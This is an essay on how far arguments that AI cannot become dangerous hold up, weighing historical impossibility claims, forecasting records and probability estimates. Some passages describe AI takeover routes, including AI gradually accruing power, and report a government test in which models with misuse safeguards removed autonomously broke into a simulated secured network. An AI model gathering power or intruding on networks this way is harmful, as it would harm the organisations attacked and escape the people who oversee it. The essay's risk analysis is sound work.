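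Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes several ways the case for catastrophe could work before listing its weaknesses. An AI might reach "exceptional heights of intelligence" and invent extremely powerful technology. Chaos and the need for experiments are most relevant to this scenario. But some very destructive ideas might also be within reach of minds "only mildly beyond our own", and that might be enough.

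Grace also describes a gradual route, on which AI systems gather more power and resources than people have. Companies and governments could hand over the power themselves, one decision at a time, so slow institutions don't block that route. The delays would still help by giving people years to notice and change their minds.

Computer networks provide the best recent evidence. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards against misuse switched off, broke in without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*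 (Zorz, 2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. Nobody responded to the intrusion, the network was small, and a configuration error gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. At a real company, 15 hours might be long enough for security staff to notice and shut out an intruder. So the result doesn't show that these models could defeat an organisation that actively defends itself.

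It does show that the models could do this work without long-range forecasts or new physics. They did have to learn by observation and experiment, as Pinker would expect. AISI's report, which Zorz quotes, says they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. All of this took only hours on a computer network.

Replying to Thompson in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything, so they don't rely on slow adoption to prevent attacks. Their case about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what they call resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

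Defenders, however, usually have to wait for organisations to act. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its software has to test the fix, find a time to shut the system down and train staff in any new procedure. The slowness that gives workers time to adapt to AI can therefore leave the hospital exposed for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest heavily in resilience, but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to do so.

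## How the two kinds of argument have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change the economy slowly, and so far they have been right. Few of the other sceptics' predictions have been as accurate. The table covers all nine arguments, with outcomes up to early December 2026.

| Argument | Claimed strength | Actual strength | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | Impossible for any computer | A conjecture about human minds | None with a date; in practice, that hard mathematics stays human | AI proved famous open conjectures in 2026 |
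| Symbols without understanding (Searle, Bender and Koller, Chomsky) | Impossible for any program, or for any model trained only on text | No limit on performance; a bet on what text can teach | Text-only models cannot do small sums | Failed within the year |
| Complexity (Landgrebe and Smith) | Mathematically impossible | Engineering bet | No program will hold a conversation | Failed, unless talking to a chatbot doesn't count |
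| Intractable learning (van Rooij and colleagues) | Impossible if a conjecture holds | Shows nothing about human behaviour in particular | Learning from data won't come close to human cognition | AI matches people at many tasks, but the authors exempt narrow ones |
| Limits of one design (Minsky and Papert, Sikka and Sikka) | Impossible for that design | Correct for one layer or one pass | Deeper networks are "sterile"; agents must fail at long calculations | Deeper networks worked; written steps and tools lift the limit |
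| Compounding errors and invented facts (LeCun, Xu and colleagues) | Unavoidable | Depends on the error rate | Long answers become worthless | Failed for software tasks; some models still invent many facts |
| Data, chips or methods run out (Marcus and others) | Difficult | Difficult | Progress stalls | No stall yet; the best tests come between 2028 and 2032 |
| Self-improvement fizzles (Chollet, Thorstad) | From "impossible" to unlikely | A bet on one ratio | Progress slows even when AI does the research | Undecided |
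| Limits in the world (Heninger and Johnson, Narayanan and Kapoor) | Impossible to predict chaos far ahead; slow to change institutions | Correct about chaos; a bet about institutions | The world of 2027 looks much like 2025 | Mostly right about the economy |

The in-principle arguments mostly failed at the bridging premise, and very little of their mathematics was wrong. Lucas's argument requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Sikka and Sikka's requires an agent to stop after one pass through its layers. Van Rooij and colleagues came closest to a mathematical mistake, because their proof uses one symbol for two different things. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, by contrast, was only a conjecture, and AI systems refuted it in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean.

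Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend searching an argument for hidden assumptions of this sort. They find one in Lucas, who has to assume that a real program is more like an agent that instantly knows everything it could prove than like a human being. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark well over half of the impossibility results on their list as proved. They assume from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable, so they don't read any of those proofs as ruling that out.

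The obstacles behind the engineering bets were often real, but the sceptics mostly lost because people found ways round them sooner than expected. At OpenAI, for example, progress from pretraining stalled for a while, but by then the company had other ways to improve its models.

Counting failures is a little unfair to the in-principle arguments. A claim that machines will *never* do something can be proved wrong at any time, but waiting can't prove it right, as it can for a prediction with a date. The nine arguments are also an odd sample because people still debate them, and impossibility claims that everyone accepts attract no debate. Older cases, and cases from outside AI, give a better idea of how such claims usually turn out.

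### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, claimed in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out what "pen" means in the sentence "The box was in the pen." In his example, Little John has been looking for his toy box and has just found it. A translator has to know whether "pen" means a writing tool or a child's playpen. People can tell easily because they know how big boxes, pens and playpens are.

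His colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. He admitted that one could imagine a machine making the same inferences, but said nobody had seriously proposed how to build one.

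That admission weakens his claim from "no imaginable program" to "no program that anyone has proposed". Elsewhere in the same few pages, he says only that good automatic translation is out of the question for the "foreseeable future". Two years later he made a stronger claim again, writing that the quality of machine translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

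Bar-Hillel had a good argument for expecting slow progress. Suppose a 20-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English versions because its words are ambiguous. If a program settles the meaning of sixteen words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. But those four words are the harder ones, and Bar-Hillel expected them to take many times as much work as the first sixteen. He recommended that people correct the machine's output.

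Bar-Hillel's forecast held for about half a century, but his broader claim about every imaginable program was wrong. Today's language models correctly interpret "pen" as a playpen in his example, although the example is now too famous to be much of a test. He was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he didn't expect a machine to pick up that knowledge from text. His longer paper of the same year, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, criticizes the "overestimation of statistics", yet statistical learning from enormous amounts of text eventually supplied that knowledge.

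### Dreyfus and the chess programs

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher from outside the field, checked the progress of these predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

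Dreyfus found that the chess program Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in 1960. Another program had found a geometry proof that one admirer said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it back to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. He saw the same quick early success, followed by unexpected trouble, in games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

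Dreyfus was right that Simon's dates were far too early. No program proved a well-known conjecture that had defeated mathematicians until 1996, and Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997.

He also tried to explain the trouble. People, he argued, notice things at the edge of their attention, separate what is essential from what is incidental, and cope with ambiguity, and digital computers can do none of these. He sorted tasks into four areas:

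- **Simple association**, such as looking up words in a dictionary. Computers could do this.
- **Everyday activity without strict rules**, such as understanding ordinary language. This was "totally intractable" for them.
- **Simple formal tasks**, such as draughts and elementary logic. Computers already did well here.
- **Complex formal tasks**, such as chess and difficult proofs. Computers would make only limited progress.

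He concluded that "the boundary is near", but admitted he could not prove in advance that AI would fail, and asked readers to compare its promises with its results. His case was therefore an engineering bet, though he often worded it as a claim about what digital computers can do in principle.

Even Dreyfus's diagnosis was wrong for chess. Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second and scoring them, an approach Dreyfus had thought would not get far. The MIT program Mac Hack had beaten Dreyfus himself in 1967. Seymour Papert complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none existed.

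Hubert Dreyfus was much more accurate about language. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that programmers can write down everything people know as explicit rules. Programs built that way never learned to handle ordinary conversation. In 1965 he had quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suggested that such problems might need a different kind of computer. Much like a neural network, it would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, and its parts would have no simple, easily described function.

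Dreyfus correctly saw what was wrong with hand-written rules, but he mistakenly assumed that digital computers could only follow such rules. He therefore concluded that an intelligent machine could not be a digital computer. A neural network, however, is a program that an ordinary digital computer can run. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart contrasted the school of AI that relied on logic with the one that imitated neurons and relied on learning.

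Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions astonishingly prescient for 1965 and say he went wrong mainly by pushing them to extremes. They add that his success would have been very hard to foresee. The scientists who organised the first AI conference, at Dartmouth College in 1956, were far better qualified and had a careful plan, but they were far too optimistic in hoping for significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improving machines in a single summer.

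### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found disappointment almost everywhere and attributed much of it to the "combinatorial explosion". In chess, for example, if each position allows about 30 moves, looking four moves ahead (two by each player) means examining 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play, and looking eight moves ahead means examining about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further in the same time.

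Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when people filled them with detailed knowledge of one subject. He thought it unrealistic to expect the twentieth century to produce general systems that learn from a large body of knowledge, and he refused to speculate about what might come later. His forecast was right, unlike those of scientists he respected, who had told him that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

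He was less accurate about narrower tasks. He thought handwriting recognition seemed "completely out of reach", but by 1998 a neural network from LeCun's group was reading several million cheques a day.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that a heuristic (a rule of thumb that guides a search) is meant to reduce it. This was a fair correction, but it didn't make the available heuristics any better. McCarthy also mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs didn't get past the level of a good amateur by 1978. He lost it when the chess master David Levy beat the best program that year.

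The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact, and no computer will ever examine every possible game of chess. But Lighthill's forecast depended on the assumption that people would have to supply the judgement about which moves deserved attention. He wrote that in chess programs humans supplied the intelligence and the computer contributed speed. That was true in 1972 but no longer true by 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned to judge Go positions by playing against itself. Lighthill had protected his main forecast by giving it an end date, but the way people used it did damage, because his report set off a loss of confidence in British AI research that lasted almost a decade.

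### Impossibility claims outside AI

The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in 1901 that a flying machine able to carry even one person wherever they wanted would require discovering a new metal or a new force. One of his reasons, which was correct, was that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so a design that works for a small bird may not work for a person. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 41% faster if its engine is powerful enough. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with a light petrol engine.

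Rutherford's remark about "moonshine" in 1933 also had a sound basis. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. He was right about that method, but the chain reaction that Szilard thought of the next day uses neutrons, and each split atom releases the neutrons that split the next ones.

Quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of many results, and some physicists suspected that hidden variables, facts missing from the theory, settle each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann offered a proof that this is impossible. The physicist John Bell found the flaw, which a simple example shows. Measuring a certain particle's spin in one direction, x, gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it in a direction y at right angles to x. Quantum mechanics also defines a quantity x + y, and measuring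 that always gives √2 or −√2.

Von Neumann required the hidden value of x + y to equal the hidden value of x plus the hidden value of y. Two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so no hidden values can meet this requirement. His calculation was correct, but the premise that linked it to nature was wrong. Bell pointed out in 1966 that there is no reason to require hidden values to add up, because measuring x + y takes a different arrangement of the apparatus, and in quantum mechanics only the *averages* have to add up. David Bohm had already published a working theory with hidden variables in 1952.

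Other impossibility claims have held. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775, about seventy years before physicists established that energy is conserved, and still nobody has built one. Armstrong and colleagues treat the conservation of energy as a prediction that no such machine will ever work.

Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and that result has held too. Suppose a program H could do it. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

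Existing examples would have helped people tell these claims apart beforehand. Birds flew, and radium was known to give off energy from its atoms, so flight and the release of atomic energy were clearly possible. But nobody had ever seen a machine do work forever without a source of energy.

The scope of each argument also hinted at how well it would hold up. Newcomb allowed for a new metal or force, and Rutherford's evidence came from one type of experiment, so both were really describing the methods of their day. The aeroplane didn't overturn any physical law, whereas a working perpetual motion machine would overturn one that physicists rely on everywhere. Turing's theorem is about programs, so applying it to them requires no bridging premise. Even so, it rules out less than people often assume. For example, Microsoft researchers have written a tool that proves that many real programs will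 finish.

Von Neumann's proof is the most worrying case because no familiar example contradicted it, so people could catch the mistake only by questioning the premise. The mathematician Grete Hermann did so in 1935, but few physicists noticed. Bell later proved a narrower result, that no theory of hidden variables can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics unless it lets events affect distant ones faster than light. He stated that condition openly, physicists tested the predictions by experiment, and his theorem has stood for more than sixty years.

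### The optimists' record

People who expected fast progress have often been wrong too. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* collects examples, including Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Marvin Minsky said in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him.

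Driverless cars are a more recent case. In 2016 Ford promised a fleet of taxis without steering wheels by 2021, but it closed the project in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, so the technology was possible but arrived later and in far fewer places than these companies expected.

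Turing's forecast was better than most. He expected machines to do well at his imitation game by about 2000, which was about 25 years too early. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 for how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams reports that it has held up surprisingly well.

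These examples don't show how often either side is wrong, because lists of famous mistakes leave out the optimists who were right and the sceptics who correctly doubted Simon's chess prediction or Tesla's robotaxi predictions. Correct doubts are especially easy to forget, because nothing happens to remind people of them. Collecting predictions before checking how they turned out would avoid this bias.

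### What happens when someone counts

Few people have systematically studied futurists' track records. The blog Cold Takes describes a wide search for such studies, which found mainly that these records are hard to judge.

Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they were made, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Excluding dates after 2100, the predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. The researchers concluded that the predictions were little better than guesses.

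They suggest this is because progress that needs only money and hard work is fairly easy to predict, whereas progress that needs a new idea is not. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example, since nobody could predict when it would be proved.

Expert forecasts have also kept changing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that the combined forecasts had moved later since 2016, and its own 2019 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The forecasts then moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest large survey has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey from the year before. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap is a reason not to take either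 date very seriously.

Technology forecasts are generally less accurate over longer periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead came true, but only 14% of longer ones. Forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% right for computers and communication and less than 50% right for other fields. Computing was therefore unusually predictable over that period, although AI was not.

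Forecasts of when AI would be able to do particular tasks have been both too early and too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI experts' predictions with what happened. The experts expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it could do so in 2021. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none had done so by the time of the comparison. Open Philanthropy describes an analysis of 152 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than the site's average for all subjects.

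The most careful test so far is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gives results for the first 38 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI progress that actually happened.

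| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the people with the best general records underestimated it more. Expecting little change works for most forecasting questions but leads to errors when a field changes quickly. However, four questions about AI, all answered during the same burst of progress, are a small sample, and if one advance in training methods raised all four scores, the forecasters made only one mistake.

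The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times that amount. So the tournament doesn't show that forecasters generally underestimate new technology.

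Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

The tournament also found that accurate forecasters disagree about the long-term dangers. People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so the results don't show whose estimate of the risk to trust. The next group of questions comes due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

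## How much weight each kind deserves

Forecasting records don't show whose estimate of the danger to trust, so readers have to weigh the arguments themselves. The weight of an in-principle argument depends on how likely it is to succeed, because if it does, it rules out the danger permanently. An engineering bet will probably fail one day, so readers need to estimate how long the engineering difficulty will last.

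### Testing a claim of impossibility

An in-principle argument shows that AI can't become dangerously capable only if three things are true:

1. Its reasoning is valid, and any conjecture it relies on is true.
2. Its bridging premise holds, so the result applies to real AI systems and real tasks.
3. The barrier lies below the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous.

A reader can estimate a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the three numbers.

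The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues makes a good example. If we read it as a claim about learning arbitrary patterns, the proof works as long as the conjecture behind it is true, so suppose we give its reasoning 0.95. The bridging premise is that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Nobody has shown this, so 0.2 seems generous. Then suppose there is a 0.5 chance that AI unable to learn to behave like a person would also fail at hacking, research and the other tasks on Carlsmith's list. The result is

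0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.095,

or about one in ten. If Carlsmith's 65% for his first premise took no account of this theorem, it should fall to about 59%.

With these illustrative numbers, a computer check that made the reasoning certain would raise the result only from 0.095 to 0.1, while proving the bridging premise would raise it to 0.475. The bridging premise is therefore the better place to look for weaknesses.

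Even experts can overlook a bridging premise. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) describes how physicists in the 1960s hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate one kind of particle to another. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, if five conditions hold, the two can exist side by side but can't mix. Most physicists gave up on the idea. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups working on other problems found a way to mix them, and their first papers didn't mention the theorem. Coleman and Mandula had also assumed, without listing it as a condition, that symmetries always form a structure called a Lie algebra. Mathematicians had been writing about a more general structure since the mid-1950s. So a bridging premise deserves some doubt even when every listed condition looks right.

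A limit can also be real but too high to prevent dangerous capability. A theorem from the 1980s shows that if computers exchange messages with no limit on delays, and even one of them may crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that they will reach a common decision. Procedures that include random choices avoid this limit, because the chance that they never reach a decision is zero. *Impossibility proofs* quotes the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who observed that developers often keep trying after a proof of impossibility because their goals are flexible. If they can't do something with certainty, they may settle for doing it with high probability, and someone attacking a network can do the same.

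The argument from chaos is weak at this last step. Its mathematics is secure and the weather is chaotic, but few dangerous tasks need long-range forecasts. If the three steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.05, the argument has about a 5% chance of ruling out dangerous AI. For most arguments, the last probability should also fall over time, because whenever a machine succeeds at a task on Carlsmith's list, any remaining barrier must lie above the level of ability that task requires.

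### How sure can a sceptic be?

Some sceptics give a tiny probability instead of claiming impossibility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why readers shouldn't take such a number at face value. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the sceptic's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. The sceptic's number is only P(X | A). A sceptic who calls X impossible is setting P(X | A) to zero, which leaves the second half of the formula untouched.

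Suppose a sceptic calculates a one-in-a-million chance that dangerously capable AI will be feasible by 2070. We are 95% sure that the calculation is sound, and would otherwise accept Carlsmith's 65%. The probability is then

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0325,

or about 3%, more than 30,000 times the sceptic's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the sceptic made a mistake, so changing "one in a million" to "impossible" would make almost no difference.

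To gauge how often scientific arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One analysis of the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly chance of it turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

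The RHIC's safety case did have a gap, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, and if they had, nobody would be here to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the accelerator had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of even lower probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

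A sceptic can become more confident by adding arguments that don't share a weak point. The collider analysis gave several reasons not to fear black holes, including that they should evaporate at once. It also argued that if black holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would have made them too, and those black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Weak arguments against dangerous AI could add up. If three independent arguments each had a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 27% (1 − 0.9³). But the arguments by Landgrebe and Smith and by van Rooij and colleagues both depend on human behaviour being too hard to learn from data. If it isn't, both fail, so together they add much less than two independent arguments would.

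### How long will an obstacle hold?

An engineering bet depends on an obstacle lasting. Laplace's rule, which estimates the bias of a coin from past tosses, gives a crude first estimate of how likely the obstacle is to be overcome in any one year. If it has lasted N years, the rule puts the chance that it is overcome next year at 1/(N + 2), or 5% after 18 years. If the chance stayed at 5% a year, the obstacle would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten more years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty.

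The yearly chance of overcoming the obstacle should rise if people work harder on it or get better tools. If AI makes research twice as fast, a yearly chance of 5% becomes almost 10%, and the chance that the obstacle lasts ten more years falls from 60% to 36%.

Sceptics often list several obstacles, estimate the probability of overcoming each, and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Each probability below applies only if the earlier conditions are met.

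| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| The AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% |
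| A pandemic doesn't stop it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't stop it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. They say the result would be misleading if they had overlooked other routes to such AI, or had judged each condition without really assuming that the earlier ones were met. They believe they avoided both mistakes.

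The second mistake is hard to avoid, because one advance can remove several obstacles at once. Training large neural networks on text gave machines much of the everyday knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought they could never have, and also taught them to write programs. AI that can do AI research might be another such advance, since it could find better algorithms, speed up learning and cut running costs. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates, the first three conditions have a 3.8% chance of all being met. If there is a 30% chance that automated research meets all three, and a 3.8% chance that they are met if it doesn't, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 3.4%.

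That is still low, largely because the list includes robots, factories and political stability. An AI-run economy may need those, but an AI that breaks into a power company's network doesn't. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that running costs are irrelevant to a single devastating attack, which has to work only once. They also regard AI as a potential threat to humanity's survival. Their 0.4% estimate is therefore much less reassuring than it seems.

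But it is a proper bet, because it has a date and a condition under which it loses. Newport claims that superintelligence needs many more innovations. He could make that a proper bet too by naming a few of them and a year before which he expects nobody to achieve them.

Even a bet with a date can be a poor test. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered a contest whose judges gave such AI roughly a 10% to 45% chance of arriving by 2043. If it hasn't arrived by then, they will have assigned that outcome a probability of 99.6%, and the most sceptical judge about 90%. Those probabilities are so close that the result would be weak evidence about who had the better argument. Predictions about the separate steps, such as running costs in 2030, would be more informative and could be checked sooner.

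### Do the people who warn meet the same standard?

Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." This is a fair reply to anyone who bases a forecast about AI only on the existence of brains, since we can't tell from that when a machine will match them. I. J. Good had an argument for an intelligence explosion, but he wrongly expected it in the twentieth century.

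*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the claim that superintelligence is "just a matter of time" because nothing in principle prevents it. It then argues that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter in *The basic argument for AI safety* replies that, with so many possible decades, any particular one has only a very small chance.

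The 1% estimate may well be too low, but possibility alone can't justify it, since flying pigs are also possible and nobody would give them a 1% chance. The estimate has to be based on evidence about progress, such as how quickly AI has become able to finish longer tasks. The commenter ignores that evidence too, by treating a decade of rapid progress like any other.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport describes a related mistake. He thinks that after ChatGPT came out, many people who had asked what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived began to ask what would happen *when* it did. ChatGPT was a good reason to consider superintelligence more likely, but not to treat it as certain.

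Ord and colleagues point out that doubts about an argument also lower extremely high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of dangerous AI by 2035, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case 30% would be reasonable. The overall probability is then about 85%. People who warn of dangerous AI should also say what would show they were wrong, as the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues does.

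Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". He contrasts it with what he calls the "superintelligence perspective", which combines three forecasts:

- AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and progress will speed up dramatically.
- Systems far more capable than any person at almost every mental task will quickly follow.
- They will transform the world very soon afterwards.

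Responsible sceptics, as Williams defines them, accept that AI is improving rapidly but expect self-improvement to be slower than forecast, superintelligence to be less powerful and more uneven, and social change to be more gradual. They don't dismiss language models as stochastic parrots, confidently predict that deep learning will soon stop improving, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. His examples include Pinker and Narayanan.

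One of Williams's reasons is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and these forecasts describe the largest and fastest change in human history. This is a sensible starting point, but evidence can raise a low probability considerably. Someone who gives the claim a 1% chance, then sees evidence 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, should end up at about 17%.

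Williams adds that he knows of no knockdown argument against the superintelligence perspective. Responsible sceptics therefore have to allow that it might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in decisions that affect everyone. His position fits the record of the nine arguments better than any claim of impossibility, because the strongest remaining arguments are about speed. He is a little hard on predictions of a wall, though, since someone who gives a wall a 20% chance by 2029 and says what would count as one is being responsible.

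### What to do while a bet is running

A sound proof that machines can't become dangerously capable would let people permanently stop preparing for machines that are, though they would still have to deal with criminals who use weaker AI. Even a good bet on engineering difficulty can't justify stopping for good, because the difficulty would at most give people more time.

The value of that time depends on how long the preparations take. Suppose an obstacle has a 5% chance of giving way each year, and it would take eight years to develop reliable ways of controlling very capable AI. If the work starts now, the obstacle has a 34% chance of giving way before the work is finished. If people first wait five years to see whether the obstacle holds, the chance rises to 49%.

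Waiting has worked for most inventions, as Häggström acknowledges. When an early aeroplane crashed, others learned from it and built a better one. He argues that a superintelligent AI with badly chosen goals might leave nobody able to try again, so people need to prepare before they know exactly what the technology will look like.

Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for the problem that anyone could demand precautions against a disaster, however unlikely, by describing a big enough one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the problem doesn't arise here, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA against launching in the cold. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

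Preparing too early can also waste effort. Safety rules worked out for perceptrons in 1969 would have been mostly useless for later systems, which worked so differently. If a sceptic makes a good case that dangerous AI is 20 years away, it makes sense to start with work that will be useful whatever the design, such as securing the networks of hospitals and power companies, and to put off work that depends on details nobody knows yet.
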